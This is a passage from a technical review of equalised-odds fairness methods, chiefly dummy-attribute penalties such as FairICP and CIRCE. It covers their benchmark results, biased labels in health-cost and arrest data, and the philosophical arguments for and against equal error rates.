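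- In the first, each of K attributes influences one feature. The label is the sum of these K features, K others that are unrelated to the attributes, and noise.
- In the second, one attribute influences one feature, and the label is the sum of this feature, one unrelated feature and noise. Another K attributes have no effect on the label, but the method has to handle them too.

K was 1, 5 or 10. A feature influenced by an attribute A had mean √w·A and variance 1 − w, with w = 0.9 for strong dependence and 0.6 for weak. Each of 100 runs used 500 people for training and 400 for testing. The predictor was linear and the discriminator was a neural network.

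Four methods differed only in how they made the dummies: FairICP, the original method of Romano and colleagues, FairCP, and an "oracle" version of FairICP. FairCP permuted the real attributes but used a model of A given Y. The oracle used the true distribution of Y given A, which no developer would have in practice. It was otherwise identical to FairICP, so any shortfall of FairICP from the oracle must come from estimating that distribution.

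Without the penalty, every method was ordinary regression, which predicted well but violated equalised odds severely. Stronger penalties reduced the violation and increased the prediction error. As the number of attributes grew, FairICP stayed close to the oracle and achieved better combinations of error and fairness than the original method and FairCP did. This held in both populations and for both strengths of dependence. In the preprint, the original method fell further behind in the population with irrelevant attributes, and FairICP did slightly worse than the oracle with ten attributes.

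The most informative comparison is with FairCP, which also permutes real attributes but did worse than FairICP. Much of FairICP's improvement therefore comes from modelling Y given A.

Lai and Guan also measured unfairness by how often a permutation test rejected equalised odds at the 5% level. The test used ρ² as its statistic and the true distribution of Y given A. The methods ranked in much the same order by rejection rate as by ρ², which supports using ρ² on real data, where the true distribution is unknown and the test is less reliable. The printed formula for the p-value counts permutations whose statistic is no larger than the observed one. This is correct for a prediction error, which falls when the real attributes are informative, but it is the wrong way round for ρ², which rises when they are.

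Both populations are also favourable to fair training, because a fair linear rule exists that doesn't use the attributes. In the second population, let X* be the feature that the attribute influences, X′ the other one and ε the noise, with variance σ². The label is Y = X* + X′ + ε. Consider the prediction

Ŷ = X* + (1 + σ²)X′ = Y + (σ²X′ − ε)

The term in brackets has zero covariance with X′ + ε, because σ² − σ² = 0. Since these variables are normally distributed, the term is independent of the label and the attributes. The prediction is the label plus independent noise, so equalised odds holds exactly. If σ² is 1, the fair rule gives X′ twice the weight of X*, and its mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 for the most accurate rule.

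Dropping X* would not make the predictions fair, even though X′ is unrelated to the attributes. Among people with the same label, those with a high X′ tend to have a low X*, which is informative about the attributes. In the simulation, the penalty therefore has to balance the two features, and it can come close when the dummies are good. Real features may not allow such a balance.

The simulations also suit FairICP's model of the label. In the second population, for instance, the label is exactly normal around a linear function of one attribute, while the attributes are skewed and correlated. By contrast, the attribute in the medical survey used by Romano and colleagues has only two values, so estimating P(A | Y) only requires fitting a single curve, whereas a model of Y given A would have to reproduce the whole distribution of medical visits in each group. The results of Lai and Guan are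 good evidence for FairICP when there are many attributes and the label is easy to model from them, but they don't show that it is better in general.

### Penalties without a sampler

Some penalties don't use dummies. Sohn and colleagues describe one by Lee and colleagues (2022), which measures how strongly the prediction is related to the attributes and label together, then subtracts how strongly it is related to the label alone. If equalised odds holds, the attributes add no information about the prediction once the label is known, so the difference is zero. For equalised odds, the method must train four auxiliary networks alongside the predictor.

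*Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes CIRCE, a penalty that needs neither dummies nor a discriminator. Before training, the developer fits a regression that predicts functions of the attributes from the label. Subtracting these predictions leaves residuals, which capture what the label does not explain about the attributes. During training, the penalty measures how strongly functions of the model's prediction covary with these residuals.

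In the simplest version for the loan example, the residual is A minus group 1's share of people with the same label. For repayers, it is 0.75 in group 1 and −0.25 in group 0. For defaulters, it is 1/3 in group 1 and −2/3 in group 0. The covariance between approval and the residual is −0.052. This equals the difference between the two covariances that Romano and colleagues compare in their second penalty, −0.115 with the real attributes and −0.063 with the dummies, so their covariance term is related to CIRCE but simpler.

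The full version of CIRCE also uses functions that combine attribute and label, so it can separate the shortage of 36 approvals among group 1's repayers from the shortage of 16 among its defaulters. It can therefore detect violations that cancel out in the simple covariance. The original method needs its discriminator to detect these violations.

The developer fits the regression only once because it doesn't involve the predictor. According to *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, earlier penalties repeat a regression on every small batch of training data, which makes them noisier and can make them less effective in complex tasks.

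CIRCE still depends on a regression that estimates how the attributes vary with the label. If the regression misses part of that relation, the residuals remain correlated with the label, and the penalty discourages accurate predictions. With the simple covariance, a regression that left out the label would push the lender towards demographic parity, just as the original covariance term does when the dummies are drawn without regard to the label.

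## Results on real datasets

Romano and colleagues, Sohn and colleagues, and Lai and Guan all tested dummy attributes on public datasets. Each paper compared its own method with others, and the two later papers included the original dummy method in the comparison.

### The original experiments

Romano and colleagues used three datasets, each with a protected attribute that takes two values.

| Dataset | Records | Label | Protected attribute | Group sizes |
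|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey | 15,656 people | Use of medical services | Race | 9,640 White, 6,016 non-White |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 places | Violent crime | Whether more than 10% of residents are African American | 784 above 10%, 1,210 others |
| Nursery | 12,958 applications | Recommendation, in four classes | Family's financial standing | 6,480 "convenient", 6,478 "inconvenient" |

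They trained a linear model and a neural network in four ways: without a penalty, with the dummy penalty, with the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, and with the maximal correlation penalty of Mary and colleagues. They repeated this on 20 random splits of each dataset.

On the medical and crime data, the models trained without a penalty had low p-values even though race was not among their inputs, so leaving the attribute out did not produce equalised odds. With any of the three penalties, the p-values spread from 0 to 1, as they would for a fair model. Prediction errors rose slightly, and Romano and colleagues describe their method as "a little better" than the alternatives. They published plots rather than numerical results. On the medical data, the typical errors of all eight models lay roughly between 0.88 and 0.97, so the choice of penalty made little difference.

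On Nursery, every method that seemed to satisfy equalised odds lost a lot of accuracy, though the dummy penalty lost the least. The linear model with the adversary still appeared to violate the criterion, and some errors under the maximal correlation penalty were too large to fit on the plot. Romano and colleagues also built prediction sets for Nursery with a separate threshold for each group. All the models reached the 90% coverage target in both groups. Among those that seemed to satisfy equalised odds, the neural network with the dummy penalty gave the smallest, and so most precise, prediction sets.

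One reviewer of Romano and colleagues' paper asked for the size of the violations and for curves showing how prediction error changes as the penalty gets stronger. Without these curves, readers can't tell whether a slightly lower error comes from a better method or a weaker penalty. The p-values don't resolve this ambiguity, especially on the crime data, where each test set had only about 400 places. Lai and Guan later applied a similar test to about 800 of these places at a time, and it rejected an ordinary model in only 68% of splits.

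### Tuning

Because Romano and colleagues tuned on the entire dataset, all the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They tuned every method with the same single tenfold cross-validation, so this does not obviously favour their own.

The ranges they searched don't suggest favouritism either. For numerical labels, the listed values allow 540 combinations of settings for the dummy method, 288 for the maximal correlation penalty and 1,800 for the adversary. However, the search was partly manual, and researchers usually know best how to adjust their own method.

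A developer would have to run the same search. Trying all 540 combinations with tenfold cross-validation takes 5,400 training runs. Lai and Guan measured 29 seconds per run for the original method on the crime data, which has fewer than 2,000 records. At that speed, the search would take about 43 hours.

### One attribute with two values

The supplement to the paper by Sohn and colleagues contains the fairest test of the original method by a competitor. It uses three datasets with yes-or-no labels: Adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000), law school admissions and credit card defaults. The protected attribute was race for the first two and gender for the third, and no model took it as an input. With one protected attribute of this kind, the original method can draw its dummy attributes correctly using only counts.

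Sohn and colleagues measured violations in two ways. For the relative gap, they divided one group's rate of positive predictions by the other's at each label, took the distance of this ratio from 1, and added up the distances. For the distribution gap, they took the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of scores in a group and in the whole population at the same label, and added up these differences over groups and labels. The original lender in the loan example would have a relative gap of 1.0 and, with its decisions as scores, a distribution gap of 0.5.

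They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random person with the positive label higher than a random person without it. The table gives the average of the five smallest violations among models whose AUC was above a threshold.

| Dataset | Minimum AUC | Relative gap, original method | Relative gap, Sohn and colleagues | Distribution gap, original method | Distribution gap, Sohn and colleagues |
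|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.85 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.066 | 0.070 |
| Credit default | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Law school | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Law school | 0.85 | 0.217 | 0.166 | 0.190 | 0.140 |

The two methods are about equally good, except that the original does worse on the law school data at the higher minimum AUC. Raising the minimum from 0.80 to 0.85 on that data increased the original method's relative gap from 0.014 to 0.217, so fairness can deteriorate quickly when a developer asks for more accuracy.

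These results are better evidence for the original method than its inventors' own experiments, because Sohn and colleagues had no interest in making it look good. According to their description of the objective, they also left out the covariance term, so the discriminator alone was evidently enough for these datasets.

Three other methods did much worse on Adult and the law school data. A neural version of the maximal correlation penalty, for example, had a relative gap of 0.164 on Adult and 0.891 on the law school data at the higher threshold. But Sohn and colleagues gave every method the same five penalty weights, from 0.1 to 0.9, to match their scales. The strength of a given weight may differ between penalties, so even 0.9 may have been too weak for some of the competing methods. For the four-class Nursery data, Romano and colleagues had searched weights up to 0.999999 for their own method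 and the adversary.

The way they selected results also tends to make all the methods look better than they are. They ran each setting five times, checked the model every 100 training steps on the 20% of the data held back for validation, and kept the versions that no other version beat on both accuracy and fairness. They then reported the smallest violations on the same validation data. Some of these violations will be small by chance, and methods whose results vary more are more likely to benefit from this.

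### Race and age together

Sohn and colleagues also tested protected attributes of mixed types: race and age for Adult, and gender and age for credit defaults and for employment in California in 2018. The original method had no ready-made sampler for such combinations, so they built a small generative adversarial network that turned a label and two random numbers into an artificial pair of attributes.

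With this sampler, the original method did badly. On Adult, with an AUC of at least 0.80, its relative gap was 0.358 for race and 0.162 for age, compared with 0.047 and 0.078 for the method of Sohn and colleagues. On the employment data, its relative gap was 0.155 for gender and 0.316 for age, compared with 0.066 and 0.209. The two methods differed little on the credit data. The original method had a smaller distribution gap for age on Adult, at 0.094 against 0.120, but not when the minimum AUC was 0.85.

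The generative network was unnecessary. All three labels are yes-or-no, so a developer can give each person the race and age of a randomly chosen person with the same label. This samples from the empirical P(A | Y) in the training data, whatever the number and types of attributes. The experiment therefore shows that a poor sampler can harm the original method, but it isn't evidence that the method struggles with mixed attributes when the label has only a few values.

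It is less clear why the sampler did so much damage. An inaccurate relation between attribute and label cannot be the whole explanation, because the method of Sohn and colleagues works almost as well without its correcting weights. Perhaps the network rarely or never produced some combinations of attributes, such as older non-White people. The discriminator could then recognise people with those combinations as real whatever the model predicted for them, so the penalty would do little to make the model's predictions fair for them.

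### FairICP on five tasks

Lai and Guan compared FairICP with other methods on five tasks. They trained neural networks on 60% of the data in each of 100 random splits. The preprint covered the crime data and COMPAS, and the ICML version added Adult and ACS Income. ACS Income is a sample of 100,000 people from newer census data, and its dividing line is also an income of $50,000.

The first number in each cell of the table is the prediction error, measured as mean squared error for the crime data and as the share of wrong predictions for the other datasets. The second number is ρ², the kernel partial correlation, which is about 0.10 for the lender in the loan example. Lai and Guan chose penalty weights that gave the methods similar values of ρ², so that their errors would be comparable.

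| Data | Protected attributes | No penalty | Original method | FairICP | Maximal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Share of African American residents | 0.340 / 0.130 | 0.402 / 0.023 | 0.386 / 0.016 | 0.386 / 0.026 |
| Crime | Shares of African American, Hispanic and Asian residents | 0.340 / 0.259 | 0.621 / 0.058 | 0.418 / 0.054 | 0.596 / 0.068 |
| ACS Income | Sex, race, age | 0.210 / 0.073 | Not tested | 0.215 / 0.025 | 0.220 / 0.021 |
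| Adult | Sex, race | 0.155 / 0.042 | 0.161 / 0.011 | 0.159 / 0.010 | 0.165 / 0.006 |
| COMPAS | Sex, race | 0.336 / 0.046 | 0.417 / 0.008 | 0.402 / 0.008 | 0.443 / 0.008 |

FairICP had its clearest success on the crime data with three racial shares as the protected attributes. The penalty raised its error by 23%, compared with 83% for the original method. FairICP was designed for this kind of problem, with a numerical label and several numerical attributes. However, a test rejected equalised odds in 37% of splits for both methods.

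The size of the advantage is uncertain. Lai and Guan's table gives the original method's error a standard deviation of 0.48 across splits, about ten times that of the other methods. This may be a misprint for 0.048. If it is correct, training failed badly on some splits, and the average is a poor guide to the error on a typical split. The maximal correlation penalty was also at a disadvantage, because it had no established version for several attributes. Lai and Guan averaged the coefficients for the three shares, which can miss violations that involve combinations of them.

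With one racial share as the protected attribute, the original method's error was 0.402 and FairICP's was 0.386. The difference is about a third of the standard deviation across splits.

On Adult and COMPAS, FairICP and the original method should produce almost the same dummies, because there are only four combinations of sex and race and Lai and Guan used simple counts for the original method. Yet the original method's error on COMPAS was 1.5 percentage points higher than FairICP's. Better estimation of the attribute's distribution can hardly explain this gap. It may come from the difference between permuting attributes and drawing them independently, or just from tuning and chance. Differences of this size on other datasets are therefore weak evidence that one sampler is better.

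Lai and Guan did not run the original method on ACS Income because they considered it hard to estimate the joint distribution of sex, race and age for each label. But the label is yes-or-no, as in the data used by Sohn and colleagues, so they could have drawn the dummy attributes by copying those of people with the same label. FairICP reduced ρ² on this dataset from 0.073 to 0.025 and increased the error rate by only half a percentage point. Its violations were still statistically significant in 80% of splits, which is to be expected for violations of this size with 40,000 people in each test set.

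Lai and Guan conclude that FairICP performed best on most tasks. But for yes-or-no labels and categorical attributes, exponentiated-gradient reduction was competitive with it. Agarwal and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, and it trains a series of classifiers on reweighted data. On COMPAS it had an error of 0.400 and a ρ² of 0.002, both slightly better than FairICP's. On Adult its error was 0.161, against 0.159 for FairICP, but its ρ² was half as large. A lender with a few well-defined groups may therefore not need dummy attributes.

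### Different measures, different rankings

For Adult and COMPAS, Lai and Guan also report a third measure of violations, called DEO. It adds up the absolute differences between each group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate at the same label. In the loan example it is 0.5.

| Method, on COMPAS | Error | ρ² | DEO | Splits in which a test rejected equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
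| No penalty | 0.336 | 0.046 | 0.858 | 41% |
| Original method | 0.417 | 0.008 | 0.421 | 11% |
| FairICP | 0.402 | 0.008 | 0.471 | 4% |
| Maximal correlation | 0.443 | 0.008 | 0.459 | 6% |
| Reduction | 0.400 | 0.002 | 0.460 | 5% |
| GerryFair | 0.438 | 0.020 | 0.368 | 14% |

GerryFair, a method by Kearns and colleagues (2018) that here targeted only false positive rates, had the largest ρ² of the five fairness methods but the smallest DEO. The original method was fairer than FairICP by DEO, equally fair by ρ² and less fair by the test. The rankings differ partly because ρ² gives less weight to small groups, whereas DEO counts every group equally. DEO also includes chance variation, which doesn't cancel out because DEO ignores the signs of the differences.

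The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. With the original method, ρ² fell by 83% but DEO fell by only about half. If DEO covers all four combinations of sex and race, it is a sum of eight differences, and their average fell from 11 percentage points to 5, which is still a noticeable gap.

The ordinary model's large violation was significant in only 41% of splits, although each test set had about 2,100 defendants.

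The original dummy method reduced accuracy much more on COMPAS than on Adult. In the similar set of records that Chouldechova used, about 46% of defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody will reoffend would be wrong about 46% of the time. The ordinary model's error rate on COMPAS was roughly 12 percentage points below that, and the original dummy method's was only about 4 points below. On Adult, the original method added 0.6 points to the error rate. A developer can't infer the loss of accuracy on a new problem from the loss on one of these benchmarks.

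### Training times

How a developer draws the dummies affects training time mainly through the preparation it requires. Sohn and colleagues timed the first 1,000 training steps on the Adult dataset. With one binary attribute, the original method took 0.21 minutes and theirs took 0.22. With race and age, the original method took 0.40 minutes and theirs took 0.59. Preparing the generative network brought the original method's total to 1.45 minutes, while preparing the network that estimates weights brought theirs to 0.80. Copying attributes from people with the same label would have avoided nearly all of this preparation.

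Lai and Guan timed complete training runs. On Adult, FairICP took 293 seconds, the original method 289, and the maximal correlation penalty 98. FairICP took about two to three times as long as that penalty on every task except COMPAS, though Lai and Guan describe it as only slightly slower. GerryFair was the slowest, at almost 25 minutes on Adult. Each time is for one model with one set of settings, so it excludes the search for good settings.

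### Limits of the benchmarks

All three papers use Communities and Crime, but their results cannot be combined. Romano and colleagues split places into two groups at a threshold of 10% African American residents, while the later papers used the percentage itself. The papers also measured prediction error differently, using root mean squared error, mean absolute error and mean squared error.

Tests by three groups show no clear winner between the original method and the maximal correlation penalty on this dataset. Romano and colleagues, who proposed the original method, found it slightly more accurate. Lai and Guan found it slightly less accurate with one racial share, at a similar degree of fairness. Sohn and colleagues, who used the neural version of the penalty, got a smaller distribution gap for the original method, 0.062 against 0.069, but a larger gap in average predictions, 0.094 against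 0.082.

To handle numerical labels in the crime data, Sohn and colleagues compared predictions among all places whose crime rate was below some value, instead of among places with the same crime rate. A perfect predictor can fail this comparison, as it can fail a hypothesis test on binned labels. These measures therefore partly favour models whose predictions mask real differences in the label.

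The dataset is also an odd test of fairness to people, because its records are places and its protected attribute is the makeup of their populations. A model could satisfy equalised odds across places and still be unfair to individuals within them. The data are old, combining the 1990 census with crime reports from 1995.

Ding and colleagues introduced ACS Income in *Retiring Adult* (2021) as a replacement for the Adult income dataset, yet both later papers still used Adult. Lai and Guan acknowledge published criticism of COMPAS in their preprint. The COMPAS label also has problems.

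All three papers split their datasets at random, so the training and test records came from the same population. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when base rates or features change after training. Repeating the splits doesn't test this either, and it makes the results look more certain than they are, because even a hundred splits of 1,994 places reuse the same records.

The comparisons were also run by people with a method to promote, and none followed a model that an organisation was using to make decisions. The most relevant trial for a lender would train on the lender's own earlier applications, test on later ones, and report the approval rates for each group and outcome alongside the total number of errors.

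## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

The dummy method compares people with the same label, so it treats the label as the truth about them. A developer estimates P(A | Y) from records, and the dummies reproduce whatever link between group and label those records contain. The link may reflect a real difference in behaviour, or it may come from a bank, hospital or police force that records two groups differently, and the method cannot distinguish these cases.

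### Recording errors in the loan example

Suppose the lender wrongly records 40 of group 1's 160 repayers as defaulters, perhaps because some branches log a late payment as a default. Group 0's records are correct.

| | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers in group 0 | 480 | 480 |
| Repayers in group 1 | 160 | 120 |
| Defaulters in group 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Defaulters in group 1 | 240 | 280 |
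| Chance that a repayer gets the dummy value 1 | 25% | 20% |
| Chance that a defaulter gets the dummy value 1 | 66.7% | 70% |

A model that predicts these records perfectly incurs no penalty and passes any audit that uses them, but it approves all of group 0's true repayers and only 75% of group 1's. A model that predicts actual repayment perfectly approves 40 recorded defaulters in group 1 and none in group 0. Its false positive rates on the records are therefore 14% for group 1 and 0% for group 0, so the penalty pushes training away from this model.

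For a less accurate model, the harm depends on which borrowers the lender misrecords. A model that approves 80% of recorded repayers and 20% of recorded defaulters in both groups satisfies equalised odds on the records. In group 1, it approves 96 recorded repayers and 56 recorded defaulters. The table shows its true error rates in group 1 under two assumptions. In group 0, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 20%.

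| The model treats the 40 misrecorded repayers like | Approved, of the 40 | True positive rate, group 1 | False positive rate, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other recorded defaulters | 8 | 65% | 20% |
| Other repayers | 32 | 80% | 10% |

The upper row is plausible if the features predict the recording errors, for example because the errors come from a few branches and the branch is one of the model's inputs. Group 1's repayers then have a hidden disadvantage of 15 percentage points. The lower row applies if the errors occur at random among group 1's repayers. The true positive rates then still match, but 32 correct approvals appear as mistakes in the records, and the model must refuse more of group 1's real defaulters to offset them.

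More data of the same kind would not reveal either gap. The hypothesis test would not reveal them either, because it draws its dummy attributes from the same records.

Correcting the records does not help if they are accurate but reflect unfair treatment elsewhere. For example, employers' discrimination against people with disabilities can make it harder for them to repay a loan (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, a commentary included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*).

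### Health spending as a stand-in for need

The best evidence that a reasonable-looking label can be badly biased comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra help with complex health needs. Its inputs exclude race. Its label is a patient's total medical costs in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

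Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

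The algorithm looked fair when measured against its own label, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and to differences in how patients and the health system interact, including lower trust. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

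They then trained three models without race as an input, changing only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
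| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had a much smaller effect on how well each model found costly or sick people. Doctors who reviewed the original algorithm's suggestions corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

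The study measured calibration, but its result also applies to equalised odds. A perfect predictor of cost satisfies equalised odds with cost as the label, yet it would still rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient whose care cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the remedy is a better label, and that it does not require new statistical techniques for removing correlations with race. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to replace the cost label with an index of cost and health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, fell by 84%.

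The medical survey that Romano and colleagues used as a benchmark raises the same concern because its label is use of medical services. Romano and colleagues call equalised odds a "useful safeguard" here, since the model would treat two people with the same usage alike whatever their race. But people with the same usage may have different needs. In the hospital data, Black patients had more active illnesses than White patients (1.9 against 1.2) but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.3 against 4.9). They also had more emergency visits and days in hospital, so the direction of bias in a combined count depends on which services are counted. Romano and colleagues did not compare usage with health, so their experiments can't show how biased the survey's label is.

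### Arrests as a stand-in for offending

The COMPAS data have a similar problem. The tool is meant to predict reoffending, but the data record only whether the police arrested someone again. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that racially biased policing probably distorts the relation between reoffending and rearrest, but does not measure the distortion. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, cite empirical work for the narrower claim that arrest rates for some alleged crimes differ greatly between groups that commit them at similar rates.

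A tool can satisfy equalised odds for offending but violate it on arrest records. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants reoffend in each of two groups, and the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds for offending. If chance decides which reoffenders the police catch, the tool's false positive rate on the arrest records is 28% in the heavily policed group and 34% in the other. The rate is higher in the lightly policed group because it contains more uncaught reoffenders, and those the tool correctly flags appear as false positives in the records. A developer who equalised these rates would make the tool harsher on the heavily policed group or more lenient towards the other.

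Wrongful arrests could reverse this effect, and so could a tool that relies on past arrests from the same biased policing. Arrest records alone can't show the direction of the bias. The Communities and Crime benchmark has a related weakness, because two places with the same recorded crime rate may differ in the share of crimes that residents report.

### When a fairness constraint can correct biased labels

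A fairness constraint can still help when the recorded outcomes are biased. Blum and Stangl prove that, under certain conditions, the most accurate classifier that satisfies a constraint on biased data is also the most accurate one for the true outcomes. Equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, achieves this for biased labels, but equalised odds does not.

In this model, each group has its own best rule, and each rule approves the same share of its group. A person's true label differs from the rule's decision with probability η, independently of everything else. Group 1 makes up a share r of the population, and its training data are biased in two ways. First, people with positive labels stay in the data with probability β₊, and people with negative labels with probability β₋. Each remaining positive label is then changed to negative with probability ν.

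Suppose η is 10%, ν is 50% and nobody is missing from the data. Of the people in group 1 whom the best rule would approve, 90% would repay, but only 45% have a positive label. Ordinary training therefore refuses all of group 1. Under equal opportunity, a model that refuses everyone in group 1 must also refuse everyone in group 0, which causes too many errors to be worthwhile if group 0 is large enough. The exact conditions are

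(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The upper inequality ensures that refusing everybody is not the better choice on the biased data, and the lower one does the same for approving everybody. If r is 40%, as in the loan example, and η is 10%, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is.

Equalised odds also recovers the best classifier if positive cases are missing at random and all the labels are correct, because the classifier's error rates are the same on the people who remain. It fails under label bias because flipped labels raise the best classifier's apparent false positive rate in group 1 but leave its true positive rate unchanged, as the lower row of the earlier table shows.

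The conditions for this result are demanding. The groups must have equal base rates, which Blum and Stangl acknowledge may be unrealistic. For example, if the best rules approved 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, with η still at 10%, their true positive rates would be 97% and 86%, so the constraint would exclude them even with perfect records. The errors must also be random among group 1's positive cases, and the result assumes unlimited data. The classifier's inputs must include either each person's group or features rich enough to infer it from, and a lender without the attribute may lack such features.

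*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal opportunity result to any data distribution and any class of models. It holds when the most accurate classifier in the class is fair and, in a defined sense, robust, and the bias satisfies certain simple conditions.

A developer who suspects that the records wrongly list some repayers as defaulters could compute the dummy method's penalty only for recorded repayers. Training would then aim for equal opportunity. Romano and colleagues did not test this variant, and it would not help if the errors depended on the features.

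Reweighting is an alternative when the developer is confident that the true base rates are equal. If half of each group would repay but only a quarter of group 1 is recorded as repaying, giving that quarter a weight of 3 restores the balance between repayers and non-repayers. Blum and Stangl show that this works for flipped labels alone or missing positive cases alone, but can fail when labels are biased and people are also missing from the data. For instance, missing negative cases can make the recorded base rate look normal, so the developer sees no need to reweight.

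### The case for equal error rates

Even with perfect records, philosophers disagree about whether fairness requires equalised odds. One argument for it is that errors harm people who would repay a loan. They meet the lender's requirement, so it seems wrong for their chance of approval to depend on their group. Under equalised odds, the lender can still take real differences in repayment into account and, as Hardt and colleagues describe, has an incentive to find better information.

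Checking for equal error rates also exposes discrimination that calibration misses. Suppose the lender ignores everything it knows about individuals in group 1 and gives all 400 of them a score of 40%. This score is exactly calibrated, since 40% of them would repay. But with a cutoff of 50%, the lender refuses all 160 people in the group who would repay, so the group's true positive rate is zero.

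Deborah Hellman (2020) defends a related measure, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. She treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, not as proof. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) explains that different ratios may mean that a decision-maker weighs the two types of error differently for different groups. In the loan example, the original lender has a ratio of 3 in group 0 (30% to 10%) and 0.25 in group 1 (10% to 40%), so it errs towards approval in group 0 and refusal in group 1. Equalised odds makes the ratios equal, but they can also be equal without it.

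### Long's objection

Long argues that false positive rates are the wrong measure of fairness, because a decision-maker doesn't know who will repay or reoffend and can only act on each person's estimated risk. In Long's view, a fair procedure sets a threshold by properly weighing the harm of each type of error, and applies it to everyone for whom those harms are the same. When calibrated scores and a shared threshold produce unequal false positive rates, equalising the rates means treating people with the same risk differently because of their group.

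Long's main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher reads all the papers in the same way, and in each section 20% of the Bs given should have been As. There are two wrong Bs in section 1 and four in section 2, so among students who deserved an A, 10% get a B in section 1 and 40% in section 2. A student in section 2 with a wrong B can complain about the mistake, but has no reason to prefer being in section 1, because the teacher would have read the paper in the same way there. Long concludes that a higher error rate gives nobody a complaint of unfairness unless it gives them a reason to prefer being in another group.

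This is persuasive for the students because their section has no influence on their papers, but race and sex can influence the features a model uses. In the loan example, 90% of repayers in group 0 have a long-held account, compared with 60% in group 1. If the bank opened few branches where group 1 lives, a refused repayer in group 1 has good reason to wish they were in group 0, because they would probably have had an account. Long could reply that the unfairness lies in where the bank put its branches, not in the rule for approving loans. The disagreement would then be about whether a lender is responsible for having worse information about one group than another.

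Long also considers a programme that gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants have a higher base rate of recorded rearrest, so equal false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for them. Some would then lose the payment while White defendants with the same risk received it. This is a strong objection to equalising error rates automatically, but a weaker one to choosing the criterion case by case, after considering who benefits from a positive prediction.

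Long replies to the argument from equal opportunity with a case where the outcomes are known. If 150 people are all suitable for a trip that has 120 places, a fair lottery gives each of them the same 20% chance of missing out. A lender cannot hold such a lottery among future repayers because it doesn't know who they are, so equal false positive rates only resemble one. A defender of the argument can answer that the lender could still choose between rules by their expected effects on repayers, as training for equalised odds does.

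### Coins and the spread of risk

Hedden offers a counterexample in which the base rates are equal. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and people are randomly assigned to two rooms. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It does not use the room, and no better prediction is possible.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
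| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The results in the table match the coins' chances exactly. The algorithm violates equalised odds, yet it seems to treat the people in both rooms perfectly fairly. Hedden tests eleven statistical criteria in this way, and only calibration within groups is satisfied. A single fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness.

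The error rates differ because room A has clearer cases. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel (2018) made this point about algorithms in general, under the name "infra-marginality". As Hedden reports their view, fairness depends on how an algorithm treats borderline cases, so the least risky person it flags should be equally risky in every group. Error rates also depend on people far from the border, so they are affected by how risk is spread within each group.

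In the COMPAS figures that Long quotes, the tool rated as high risk 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested (44.9%), compared with 349 of the 1,488 White defendants who were not rearrested (23.5%). Suppose the police had also arrested about 1,640 more Black people who posed little risk, received low scores and were not rearrested. The false positive rates would then be equal, but the same 805 people would still have high scores, and many more low-risk people would have been arrested.

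One reply is that people differ from coins in morally important ways. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper by Viganò, Hertweck and two colleagues which argues that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic, since rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence the coins, but maintains that a counterexample doesn't have to be realistic.

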